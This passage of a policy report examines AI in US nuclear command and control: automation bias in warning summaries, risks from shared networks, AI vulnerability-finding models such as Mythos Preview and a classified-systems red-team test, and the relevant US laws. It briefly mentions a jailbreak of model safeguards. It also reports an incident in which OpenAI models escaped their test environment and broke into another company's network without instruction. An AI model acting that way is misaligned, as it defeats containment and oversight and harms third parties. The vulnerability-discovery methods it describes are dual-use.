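Admiral Richard Correll took over Strategic Command in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and has continued the same approach. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that, at the command's 2026 symposium, he listed AI among the technologies the Pentagon was integrating as it modernized its nuclear forces. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also said that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

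### What is in use and what is still a plan

Whether NC3 already uses AI depends on what counts as AI. In February 2025, thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks met at a workshop in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records their view that AI already helped with early warning and signal processing. Most of this was "classic" AI, which follows rules that people wrote. The participants thought the military was probably exploring deep learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

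Mishra and Reiner likewise describe the tools in NC3 as narrow, each built for a particular task. Their clearest example of newer technology is Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD. Much of that data previously stayed in separate systems.

Two later accounts help show how far the other ideas have progressed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes projects to improve missile warning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits an article the pair wrote two years earlier on the opportunities and risks of nuclear AI.

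| Use of AI | Public status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detection of missile launches | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Combining sensor data for NORAD (Pathfinder) | In use | Mishra and Reiner |
| Cybersecurity of NC3 | Under way, extent unknown | Scharre and Depp |
| Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Tools to support leaders' decisions | In development in 2024 | Trevithick |
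| Finding threats in combined satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned in September 2026 | Agahi |
| Choosing routes for orders | An officer's proposal in 2025 | Trevithick |

As far as the public record shows, the uses that worry people most are therefore mostly plans. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on AI for intelligence analysis, military planning and office work, and had used AI in operations against Iran.

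Old equipment also slows the adoption of AI. Participants at the 2025 workshop thought much of NC3 was not modern enough to run it. They saw this as an opportunity to decide where AI belongs before the new systems are finished. Removing an AI component will cost far more once the Pentagon has built a system around it.

### When a leader sees only the summary

A president can't read raw data from satellites and radars, so someone always has to summarize it. Today, warning officers do this with the help of computers, and a president or general can ask them how they know. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin's 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a hypothetical in which AI replaces this whole chain. It processes the sensor data, judges that an attack is under way and gives the president a confident recommendation. A person still makes the final decision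 but has no other information to base it on.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because people may check it less. To use invented figures, suppose a program mistakes ten harmless events a year for attacks, and officers who study the sensor data catch 95% of its mistakes. On average, one false report reaches senior leaders every two years (10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year). A new program makes only two such mistakes a year, but the officers come to trust it and catch only half of them. Now an average of one false report reaches senior leaders every year (2 × 0.5 = 1), twice as many as before. Testing the program alone would miss this effect, so the Pentagon would have to test the program and its users together.

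The workshop participants had similar concerns, citing research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite visible reasons not to. They also worried that officers would lose skills they seldom used and be unprepared if the AI failed. Exercises could address both problems by sometimes giving officers a wrong summary, or none, and measuring how well they perform.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same signals as a real attack. That depends on where the AI got its data. An AI with its own connection to the sensors might have found, as the officers did, that the sensors had detected nothing. Lin's claim that someone has to look beyond the sensor data is more convincing. Agahi also thinks AI may lack the kind of political context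 that helped officers doubt the attack.

US forces used AI to help find targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and on February 28 a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the strike in arguing that people must verify the intelligence behind an AI's assessment. Whatever part the software played in that strike, people would have very little time to do this after a missile warning.

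AI could also make warnings easier to check. Agahi suggests that it could look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. This seems safer than having AI write the summary, because officers would still have all their usual evidence if it missed a fault, whereas the evidence that would reveal a mistake in a summary may never reach them.

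### Networks with several kinds of user

The second problem is that NC3 shares systems with other users, which is harder to notice from a control room because displays rarely show who else uses a system. Some NC3 equipment has always had more than one purpose. The AEHF satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces, and some warning radars also serve missile defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have discussed further integrating nuclear and conventional command networks, and that the department wants to use commercial systems to improve NC3.

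Sharing mostly helps availability, because an enemy would have to cut many more links to stop an order. The Pentagon could also benefit from commercial technology without paying for all of it.

The risk to integrity comes from changes made to suit other users of the same system. Under the 2011 warning instruction, commanders overseas accepted more false reports than officers watching for an attack on the United States. If both groups relied on one AI model, an adjustment that suited the overseas commanders could make the officers' warnings less reliable without the officers noticing. A commercial supplier might likewise update its software for its other customers without knowing how a nuclear user depended on it.

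AI could also enter nuclear work without anyone deciding that it should. Workshop participants warned that models adopted for conventional forces might spread into nuclear systems through shared networks, or that people might use the models' results for purposes no one had tested. Nuclear AI may be a low priority, as Scharre and Depp say, but that is only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon is quickly adopting AI for conventional work, which shares some data and equipment with nuclear work.

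Systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces can also cause misunderstandings between countries. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites served nuclear forces, the other side might think its nuclear forces were under attack. This could happen even if nuclear command used no AI. US officials have said that an attack on American NC3 would be highly escalatory, so an enemy that wanted to avoid nuclear war would need to know which systems were part of NC3.

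The best protection is to treat a shared network only as a carrier. The sender and receiver can encrypt and check each message themselves, so they don't have to trust anyone in between with its content. The network can still lose or delay messages, so the most important orders also need a separate route. For warning data, the Pentagon would have to keep a record of every shared model and data source, and retest their use in nuclear warning whenever one changed.

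### Is the fear of machines launching missiles misplaced?

Hardly anyone in the American debate proposes letting a computer order a nuclear strike. Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes "a misleading caricature" of the issue. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, agrees that no responsible country could leave the decision to a computer, but thinks AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate. On this view, fear of an unlikely disaster could deprive commanders of useful tools.

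They are right about the proposals, but a promise about the final decision covers only the last step. Lin makes the same criticism, noting that it is unclear whether the "loop" in which people must remain includes the assessment of warnings. If AI can make nuclear threats more effective, as *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues, other governments may see the matter differently. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimetr, would probably be the most tempted to automate.

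The officials' strongest argument is that going without AI is also risky. Sensors collect more data than people can read, and a missed warning or a slow plan could be disastrous. The Federation of American Scientists replies that no one has compared AI with other ways of getting the same benefits. It found no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be used in NC3, and recommended writing some and making such comparisons first. For example, a policy of not launching on warning could give a president hours more to decide, while faster software might save minutes. AI might even shorten the time for a decision, because leaders with quick answers may feel pressure to act quickly. Officials could fairly answer that Strategic Command does not set launch policy and has to prepare for the policy it is given.

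Lin offers a way to judge proposals one at a time. A use of AI is less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already do something similar
- people have time to review the result
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with
- the rest of the system can work without it
- people have an independent way to limit the damage if it fails

Lin doesn't combine these into a score, but the more of them a use meets, the better the case for it. Predicting when a part will wear out meets nearly all of them. Telling a president that an attack is under way meets very few, since the stakes are extremely high, there are only minutes for review and no company does anything similar. The workshop's report counted early warning among the low-stakes uses. That may be fair for rule-based programs that combine data for officers to assess, but it would be wrong for an AI that makes the assessment.

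Scharre and Depp differ from Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology mainly over pace. Mishra and Reiner think the integration of AI into NC3 is gaining momentum, relying largely on officials' statements. Scharre and Depp look at the Pentagon's priorities, which are better evidence of what it will field soon. For equipment that will serve for decades, though, officials' statements matter more because they influence the designs now under way.

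Analysts also disagree about whether treaties can help. Lin thinks governments can't verify limits on AI, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) favors cooperative agreements that would turn the general promise of human control into practical safeguards. The two positions are closer than they look, because some safeguards don't depend on verification. For example, a country gains from training its own officers to question an AI's summary whether or not its rivals do the same. A promise not to use AI to hunt an enemy's missiles would still need to be verified.

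The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, describes a danger of using AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. The military is increasingly using AI to predict when a launch is coming, the article reports, and a wrong prediction could lead people to start the war they were trying to prevent. The debate about launch decisions mostly leaves out this danger. Dual phenomenology doesn't protect against a wrong prediction, because satellites and radars can confirm that a missile is in flight but not that someone is about to launch one.

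## AI models that find software flaws, 2025 to 2026

AI could expose launch control to attack from outside even if the military used no AI in its nuclear systems. During 2025 and 2026, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, became good at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In June 2026 a US senator revealed that the government had tried one on its classified systems, with alarming results. Much of the public evidence about that model comes from Anthropic, the American company that built it and sells access to it.

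### How a model searches for flaws

An older automatic tool, the fuzzer, runs a program on millions of random inputs and detects crashes. It works without information about the code's purpose, so it can miss a mistake that shows up only under a rare combination of conditions. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, including program code, can often identify what a programmer assumed and when that assumption would fail.

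*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic ran such a search. They put a program and its source code, the text that programmers write, in an environment isolated from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it reported a flaw or concluded there was none. A separate copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers ran many copies at once, giving each a different file and starting with the files most likely to contain a flaw.

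Language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and checking a long list of these would waste experts' time. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked mainly for errors in how programs use memory, because an existing tool can confirm those automatically. They sent the developers of the Firefox web browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws.

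Mistakes in a specification, unlike memory errors, have no automatic check. The Mars Polar Lander's software did what its designers specified, so a tool that looks for memory errors would not have flagged the instruction that caused the lander's loss.

### From 2025 to Mythos Preview

Progress was fast. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that a few months earlier, language models could exploit only fairly simple flaws. A few months before that, which would be sometime in 2025, models could find only trivial ones.

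On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for that purpose. Other companies that build better programming models will therefore probably make them better at finding software flaws too, even if they don't intend to.

Two of Anthropic's tests compared the new model with Opus 4.6.

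| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in part of Firefox | 2 | 181 |
| Less serious crashes in open-source programs | 150 to 175 at the lowest level, about 100 at the next | 595 at the two levels together |
| Complete control of an open-source program | 0 | 10 |

The Firefox test measured only exploitation. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Firefox's developers had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits.

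The other two rows come from a single test on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code is public. Each model made one attempt from each of roughly 7,000 starting points, and the researchers graded the worst crash it could cause. Most crashes are of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview gained complete control in about one of every 700 attempts, which is rare, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts needs only one to work.

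Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview was substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

### A flaw that stood for 27 years

The best-known discovery was in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs firewalls and other important equipment. A feature its programmers added in 1998 to make network connections more efficient contained two mistakes. The first was normally harmless, and the second mattered only in a situation that looked impossible. Mythos Preview found that the first mistake made that situation possible, which meant that anyone who could connect to an affected machine could crash it.

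The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which is small compared with a security expert's salary. It produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

The OpenBSD flaw would have let an outsider crash a machine, but not alter a message or create a false warning. In nuclear launch control, such a crash would be an attack on availability. The flaw is still evidence that old code can contain undiscovered flaws, since specialists had maintained this code for decades without noticing it.

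An AI model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. A programmer made a harmless error in 2003, and a rewrite of the surrounding code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated tests had since run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Military testers had seen the same pattern in decades-old weapon systems, where later additions created the possible ways in for attackers.

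Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps different customers' programs apart on shared computers, but failed to use it to cross that barrier.

### What the big numbers count

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could search their own code for flaws first. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organizations also got access.

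On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most are in the partners' own products, and outsiders can't check the count. The company gave more detail about its search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage of the open-source search, May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
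| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (91% of those checked) |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 (62% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, fixed | 75 (14% of those reported) |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overestimated its severity. Anthropic knew of few fixes, partly because the project was only weeks old and partly, it thought, because maintainers had made some without announcing them. It also acknowledged that people could not keep up. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

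Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later reported less favorable results from Anthropic's public ledger, when the project was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data.

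In April, by contrast, security contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. The two samples differ, which may explain some of the gap. Maintainers also know things that a contractor may not, such as whether an outsider can reach the faulty code. Because the danger of a flaw depends on such details, the number of flaws in a system is a poor measure of its danger. These details would matter even more in a nuclear system, where a serious flaw in a part that no one can reach may be less urgent than a small one in a warning display.

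### Successors and the experts' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a successor, which it said use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to approved users and Fable 5 to the public. SC Media reported that Fable 5 blocked requests related to cybersecurity or passed them to a weaker model.

Days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to a senators' letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the government's concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30.

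While the order was in force, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that they thought it dangerous to take good tools away from defenders while America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

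Some of the signatories had an interest in the outcome, since they came from companies including Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. But Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who has been critical of Anthropic, made a similar point in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

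Anthropic's own results partly support the critics. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Mythos Preview's largest advantage was in exploiting such flaws. The British institute's results suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models in the spring, but its lead may not last long. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon.

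The letter has both good and bad implications for nuclear security. If several models can do this work, defenders don't have to depend on one company, but a rival government could also do it without Mythos. Withholding a single model might delay an attacker, but it can't be the basis for protecting a system that will be in service for decades.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as two forms of one model. In October the company opened an expanded program that let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and it moved existing Glasswing members into it.

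### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, disclosed the government's test on June 11, 2026. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Warner made the remark at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy, while arguing that the most advanced models should have to undergo testing before release. The witnesses listed in the committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from an industry group and three research organizations, so no government witness was there to confirm or correct the remark.

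*The Economist* quoted the remark, and people on social media soon turned it into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not writing this at the time. He did not claim to have seen the test.

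On June 23 the Associated Press published a narrower account from an unnamed US official, who said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the test through Project Glasswing. The official said the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, Finley reports.

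All the detailed accounts describe a red-team test of the government's own systems, not an outside intrusion. The Next Web adds that nobody has claimed the exercise compromised a real system.

The two main accounts conflict less than they seem to. Warner may have used "broke into" loosely to mean finding flaws that could let someone in. Or the testers may have exploited some flaws later or with human help, which the official didn't rule out. Warner was repeating what a general had told him, and the official was anonymous, so neither account outweighs the other. In both accounts, the model quickly found weaknesses in systems the government had tried hard to protect.

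Neither account gives the number of systems, the number or severity of the flaws, or how much the testers told the model in advance. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that the affected systems have not been publicly identified. No public account mentions launch systems, and no official appears to have said anything more about this since. "Classified systems" is a broad term that includes networks on which officials write secret reports and send secret email. Warner's "almost all" might also refer only to the systems that the agencies chose to test.

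The NSA is still interested in such models. In August its deputy director wanted access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency both breaks and protects codes, so it would want good models whatever this one test had found.

### Does the result extend to launch control?

Warner's remark about AI breaking into almost all classified systems raises the possibility that it could also break into the ones that launch missiles. The public evidence doesn't establish that it can, but there are two good reasons to take the possibility seriously.

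Nobody can show complex software to be free of flaws, as James Gosler concluded at Sandia in the 1980s. Mythos Preview's discoveries support this, since they include flaws in some of the most carefully examined programs in the world. Launch control uses a great deal of software, and far fewer people have been allowed to examine it. A capable model with full access to that software would probably find flaws.

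The other reason is that these models could reduce the need for expert labor. Many flaws have been harmless in practice because so few people had the skill and time to find them. The Defense Science Board relied on this scarcity when it sorted attackers into six tiers, with only the middle tiers and above able to discover new vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If such models become widely available, attackers in the lowest tiers could do some of the work of those in the middle. AI is less obviously useful for the top tier's methods, such as tampering with parts before delivery, which require human agents and access as well as skill.

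People who doubt the inference can point to several obstacles that remain.

#### Access to the code

Anthropic's researchers usually gave the model a program's source code and a copy it could run. An outsider has neither for a missile's launch equipment, much of which is custom-built and secret. Without a copy to run, a model can't test whether a suspected flaw is real, which is a serious obstacle.

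But source code isn't always necessary. Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview on closed-source commercial programs, working from the finished software. Secret systems increasingly contain commercial parts, which an attacker can buy and search at leisure. Secrecy therefore protects custom components much better than commercial ones, though spies can also steal code.

#### Separate networks

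In the government's test, the agencies used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The result is evidence of what an intruder might find after gaining access, but little evidence of how hard it would be to get in from outside. Launch systems have no connection to the internet, so a model running elsewhere can't reach them directly.

Air gaps have failed before, through flash drives and people who meant no harm. AI makes the consequences of such a failure worse because someone with brief access might need much less time to find a useful flaw, though AI does not by itself carry anything across the gap.

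In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into another company's network without being instructed to, according to the senators' letter. The environment can't have been fully air-gapped, since the models reached an outside network from it. The episode shows another way isolation can fail, and it is a reason to check whether systems described as isolated really are.

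#### People and physical steps

Even if a software flaw let someone send a false launch order, the order would need valid codes, and crews in at least two launch control centers would have to act on it. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls one of the principles behind such arrangements containment, meaning that a single compromised part should cause a partial failure at most. This principle is the best argument against assuming that a software flaw would lead to a launch.

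To illustrate with invented numbers how much protection these steps add, suppose an intruder must pass two software barriers and two human checks, with a 1 in 10 chance at each. If the four are independent, the chance of passing them all is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at each software barrier to 1 in 2 but leaves the chance at each human check unchanged, the chance of passing all four becomes 1 in 400 (½ × ½ × 1/10 × 1/10).

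As skeptics point out, the human checks still stop 99 of every 100 intruders who get past the software. But the overall risk is 25 times what it was, and the system now relies almost entirely on those checks. If the two software barriers shared a flaw that let an intruder pass both, the chance of a breach would double from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200. Real barriers would have very different odds, which nobody outside the government can estimate.

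Human checks such as codes and crews can stop a false order, but they can't stop a real order based on a false warning, or help if a flaw keeps a real order from arriving. One flaw like OpenBSD's, which crashes a machine without giving anyone control of it, might be enough to disable a link, although backup links would limit the damage.

The inference from Warner's remark is therefore weakest for an outsider launching a missile, the event people fear most. It is more plausible for disrupted communications and corrupted warning data, because fewer people and physical steps separate the software from the harm.

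A rival government that took the phrase "almost all of our classified systems" literally might also overestimate what its own AI could do to American launch control, even if every launch system was sound. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, only teams that thought they had a way to disable the enemy's nuclear forces chose nuclear attack.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defense (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

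Carlini and colleagues expect the models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help them, but are now a standard tool for securing software. Defenders can search code before anyone uses it, when flaws are easy to fix. Until they have fixed the backlog of flaws in software already in use, however, attackers may have the advantage.

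Defenders of launch control software have an unusually large head start in searching for flaws. The Pentagon and its contractors could run a model on every program for as long as they liked before a rival saw any of the code.

Repairs are slow, and an attacker may find the same flaw before it is fixed. Independent searchers do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had fixed before the company reported them.

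An example with invented figures shows how much the delay matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each week of finding a particular flaw that the defender already knows about, and better AI might raise that to 4%.

| Time until the repair is installed | Chance the attacker finds the flaw first, at 1% a week | At 4% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2% | 8% |
| 3 months | 12% | 41% |
| 1 year | 41% | 88% |
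| 3 years | 79% | Over 99% |

Even a much better attacker is unlikely to succeed before a two-week repair is finished, but usually succeeds if the repair takes a year. The weekly chance of success should be far lower for secret, custom-built code than for a commercial part, so the table is most relevant to equipment that outsiders can also buy.

The serious flaws that Anthropic found in its search of open-source software took two weeks to fix on average. That is roughly the time needed to write a repair, which each user still has to install. Missile crews may wait much longer for repairs because planners schedule maintenance so far ahead.

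Publishing a fix for a software flaw can temporarily increase the risk to computers that haven't installed it, because attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that turning a fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but that Mythos Preview can do it faster and without help. If a commercial supplier released a fix for a chip's software to all its customers, a missile computer with the same chip could be in more danger than before until technicians installed the fix.

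Anthropic therefore advises companies to install updates quickly and automatically where they can. Launch control can't simply follow that advice, because a hurried update might introduce a new fault. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that owners of critical old equipment decide in advance how to respond if someone finds a serious flaw in software that its maker no longer supports. That suggestion suits launch control better. The plan for an old missile system might be to disconnect a part or add a manual check while engineers test a permanent repair.

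The new systems are a better opportunity because Sentinel's software is still in development, and engineers can correct it without taking a missile off alert. Companies that own their code can also fix it quickly. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, much faster than the open-source projects fixed theirs. The Pentagon would get closer to that pace if its contracts gave it the right to search a supplier's code and require repairs before delivery.

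Engineers who know the launch system would still have to judge the results and decide which repairs come first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the builders of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Open-source maintainers disagreed with Claude about which of its findings were serious, and a model is likely to be even worse at judging flaws in a launch system whose procedures it has never seen.

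The search also creates risks. A list of unrepaired flaws in launch control would be extremely valuable to an enemy, so the Pentagon would have to guard it as closely as the codes. OpenAI's July incident is a good reason to run the search on copies of the equipment, never on missiles on alert.

Defenders also need reliable access to their AI models. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of limits the White House had imposed. According to the senators, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because refusals by American models hindered the investigation. Launch control would need a model that the military can run on its own isolated computers and that neither a supplier nor another part of the government can switch off without warning.

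## What US law and official reviews require, 2021 to 2026

Congress requires the Pentagon to look for weaknesses in launch control every year and report what it finds. The reports are secret, but the laws that require them are public and specify who must examine NC3, how often, and what the examination must cover.

| Duty | Who must act | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment of NC3 under cyberattack (10 U.S.C. 499) | The commanders of Strategic Command and Cyber Command | The law, but no reports |
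| Independent safety and security review (fiscal 2022 act) | The Department of Defense | The order and official support for it, but no findings |
| Cyber defense plan for NC3 (fiscal 2024 act) | A team of senior officers | The principles the plan must follow |
| Policy on AI and nuclear safeguards (fiscal 2025 act) | Nobody in particular | The policy itself |
| Security policy for all military AI (fiscal 2026 act) | The Department of Defense | The risks the policy must address |

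### The yearly cyber assessment

Section 499 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess, at least once a year, whether nuclear command and control could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or any other threat they identify, according to the text published by FindLaw. Each commander must state how confident they are that the deterrent would work against a "top tier" attacker. They must also describe their method and the technical basis for their conclusions. These requirements are close to what the Defense Science Board proposed in 2017.

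The report goes to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then to a council of senior officials that oversees NC3, and then to the defense secretary. The council and the secretary may add comments, but they must forward the report itself. It must reach the defense committees in Congress within 90 days after the commanders submit it.

The law also requires the Pentagon to brief the committees every quarter on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, including break-ins at contractors that may have exposed design information. If nothing happened, the Pentagon must report that too. These requirements end on December 31, 2032.

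The only public trace of the first assessment is a provision in the fiscal 2021 act, in which Congress ordered a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the assessment's findings and recommendations. Breaking Defense reported that the provision came from the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the plan was due by October 1, 2021, and the Pentagon also had to settle who defends nuclear command and control against cyberattack and who oversees that work. The assessment evidently produced recommendations that Congress wanted carried out, but nobody outside the government knows how serious they were.

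Section 499 has two weaknesses. First, the commander of Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise and is also one of its two assessors. The board had wanted a red team independent of whoever ran the system. Second, the law concentrates on whether the system can keep operating. A warning network could keep operating throughout an attack and still deliver false data. A careful assessor would test for that, but the law doesn't mention it.

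It is also unclear whether the law's definition of an anomaly covers accidents. The law defines one as a "malicious, suspicious or abnormal cyber incident" that could threaten national security. A chip failure like the one in June 1980 would be abnormal, but officials might not consider it a cyber incident.

Two other laws address accidents and human error more fully. Section 492, in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, requires senior commanders to assess the safety, security and reliability of nuclear command and control every even-numbered year, in reports that may be classified. Another section covers Strategic Command's annual nuclear exercises through fiscal 2032. After each exercise, the commander must report any deficiencies in NC3 or in how senior leaders made decisions, and Congress gets an unedited copy. The law encourages the President's national security adviser to take part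 every second year and requires a briefing for the President at least once every four years. These exercises would be a good place to test how leaders respond to a false warning, but the law doesn't require this.

### The independent review and the cyber defense plan

In the fiscal 2022 act, passed in December 2021, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that combines warning data. It succeeded a review that ran from 1990 to 1992. One purpose was to guard against cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use. The Biden administration endorsed the new review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, and called it the "Failsafe Review".

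This review had the widest scope of the duties in the table. It covered both weapons and warnings, and was meant to address accidents as well as attacks. It was also the only one legally required to be independent. The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 account describes only the order and the endorsement, and gives no findings. Secrecy is easier to justify for specific flaws than for basic facts such as who carried out the review and whether the Pentagon accepted its recommendations. Those facts would help the public judge how independent the review was.

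The fiscal 2024 act set up a team of senior officers from the military departments, Strategic Command, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. It required the team's leader to produce, within a year, a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", meaning a plan with milestones, based on what attackers actually do.

The plan must follow three principles. The first is zero trust, which means checking each user and device every time, even those already inside the network. The second is collecting detailed activity records from individual machines as well as from the network. The third is being able to investigate and fix suspected break-ins quickly. The Pentagon must brief Congress each year, and the team is due to disband on October 31, 2028, unless the defense secretary extends it.

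Zero trust suits a system whose air gaps may fail, because nothing inside the gap is trusted automatically. However, it can make the system less available, since a faulty check could lock out a legitimate user in a crisis. It also verifies who sent the data, not whether the data are true, so it would not have caught NORAD's faulty device in 1980.

### What section 1638 covers

The fiscal 2025 act was the first of these laws to address AI in nuclear weapons directly. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three ways in which that might happen:

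- **Weapon functions.** AI should not weaken the safeguards through the way a weapon system works, for example by interfering with a lock.
- **Validation of orders.** AI should not undermine the checks by which crews establish that an order really comes from the President or another proper authority.
- **Positive human action.** Carrying out the President's decision should still require people to do something deliberate, such as turning keys. A launch should never follow merely because nobody stopped it.

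The examples do not appear in the law. All three items concern what happens to weapons and orders, and none mentions the sensors and assessments that a President relies on before deciding. One could argue that the section also protects dual phenomenology because it is a nuclear safeguard. But an official who wanted to use AI to assess warnings could conclude from the list that Congress had not meant to restrict that use.

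Section 1638 is a statement of policy, so it sets an aim without creating a way to enforce it. It doesn't ban any kind of software, set a test that an AI system must pass, or require an official to certify that the safeguards are intact. It may still have some influence, because a member of Congress can cite it when questioning a general, and a program manager can cite it when refusing a risky design.

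### The fiscal 2026 act

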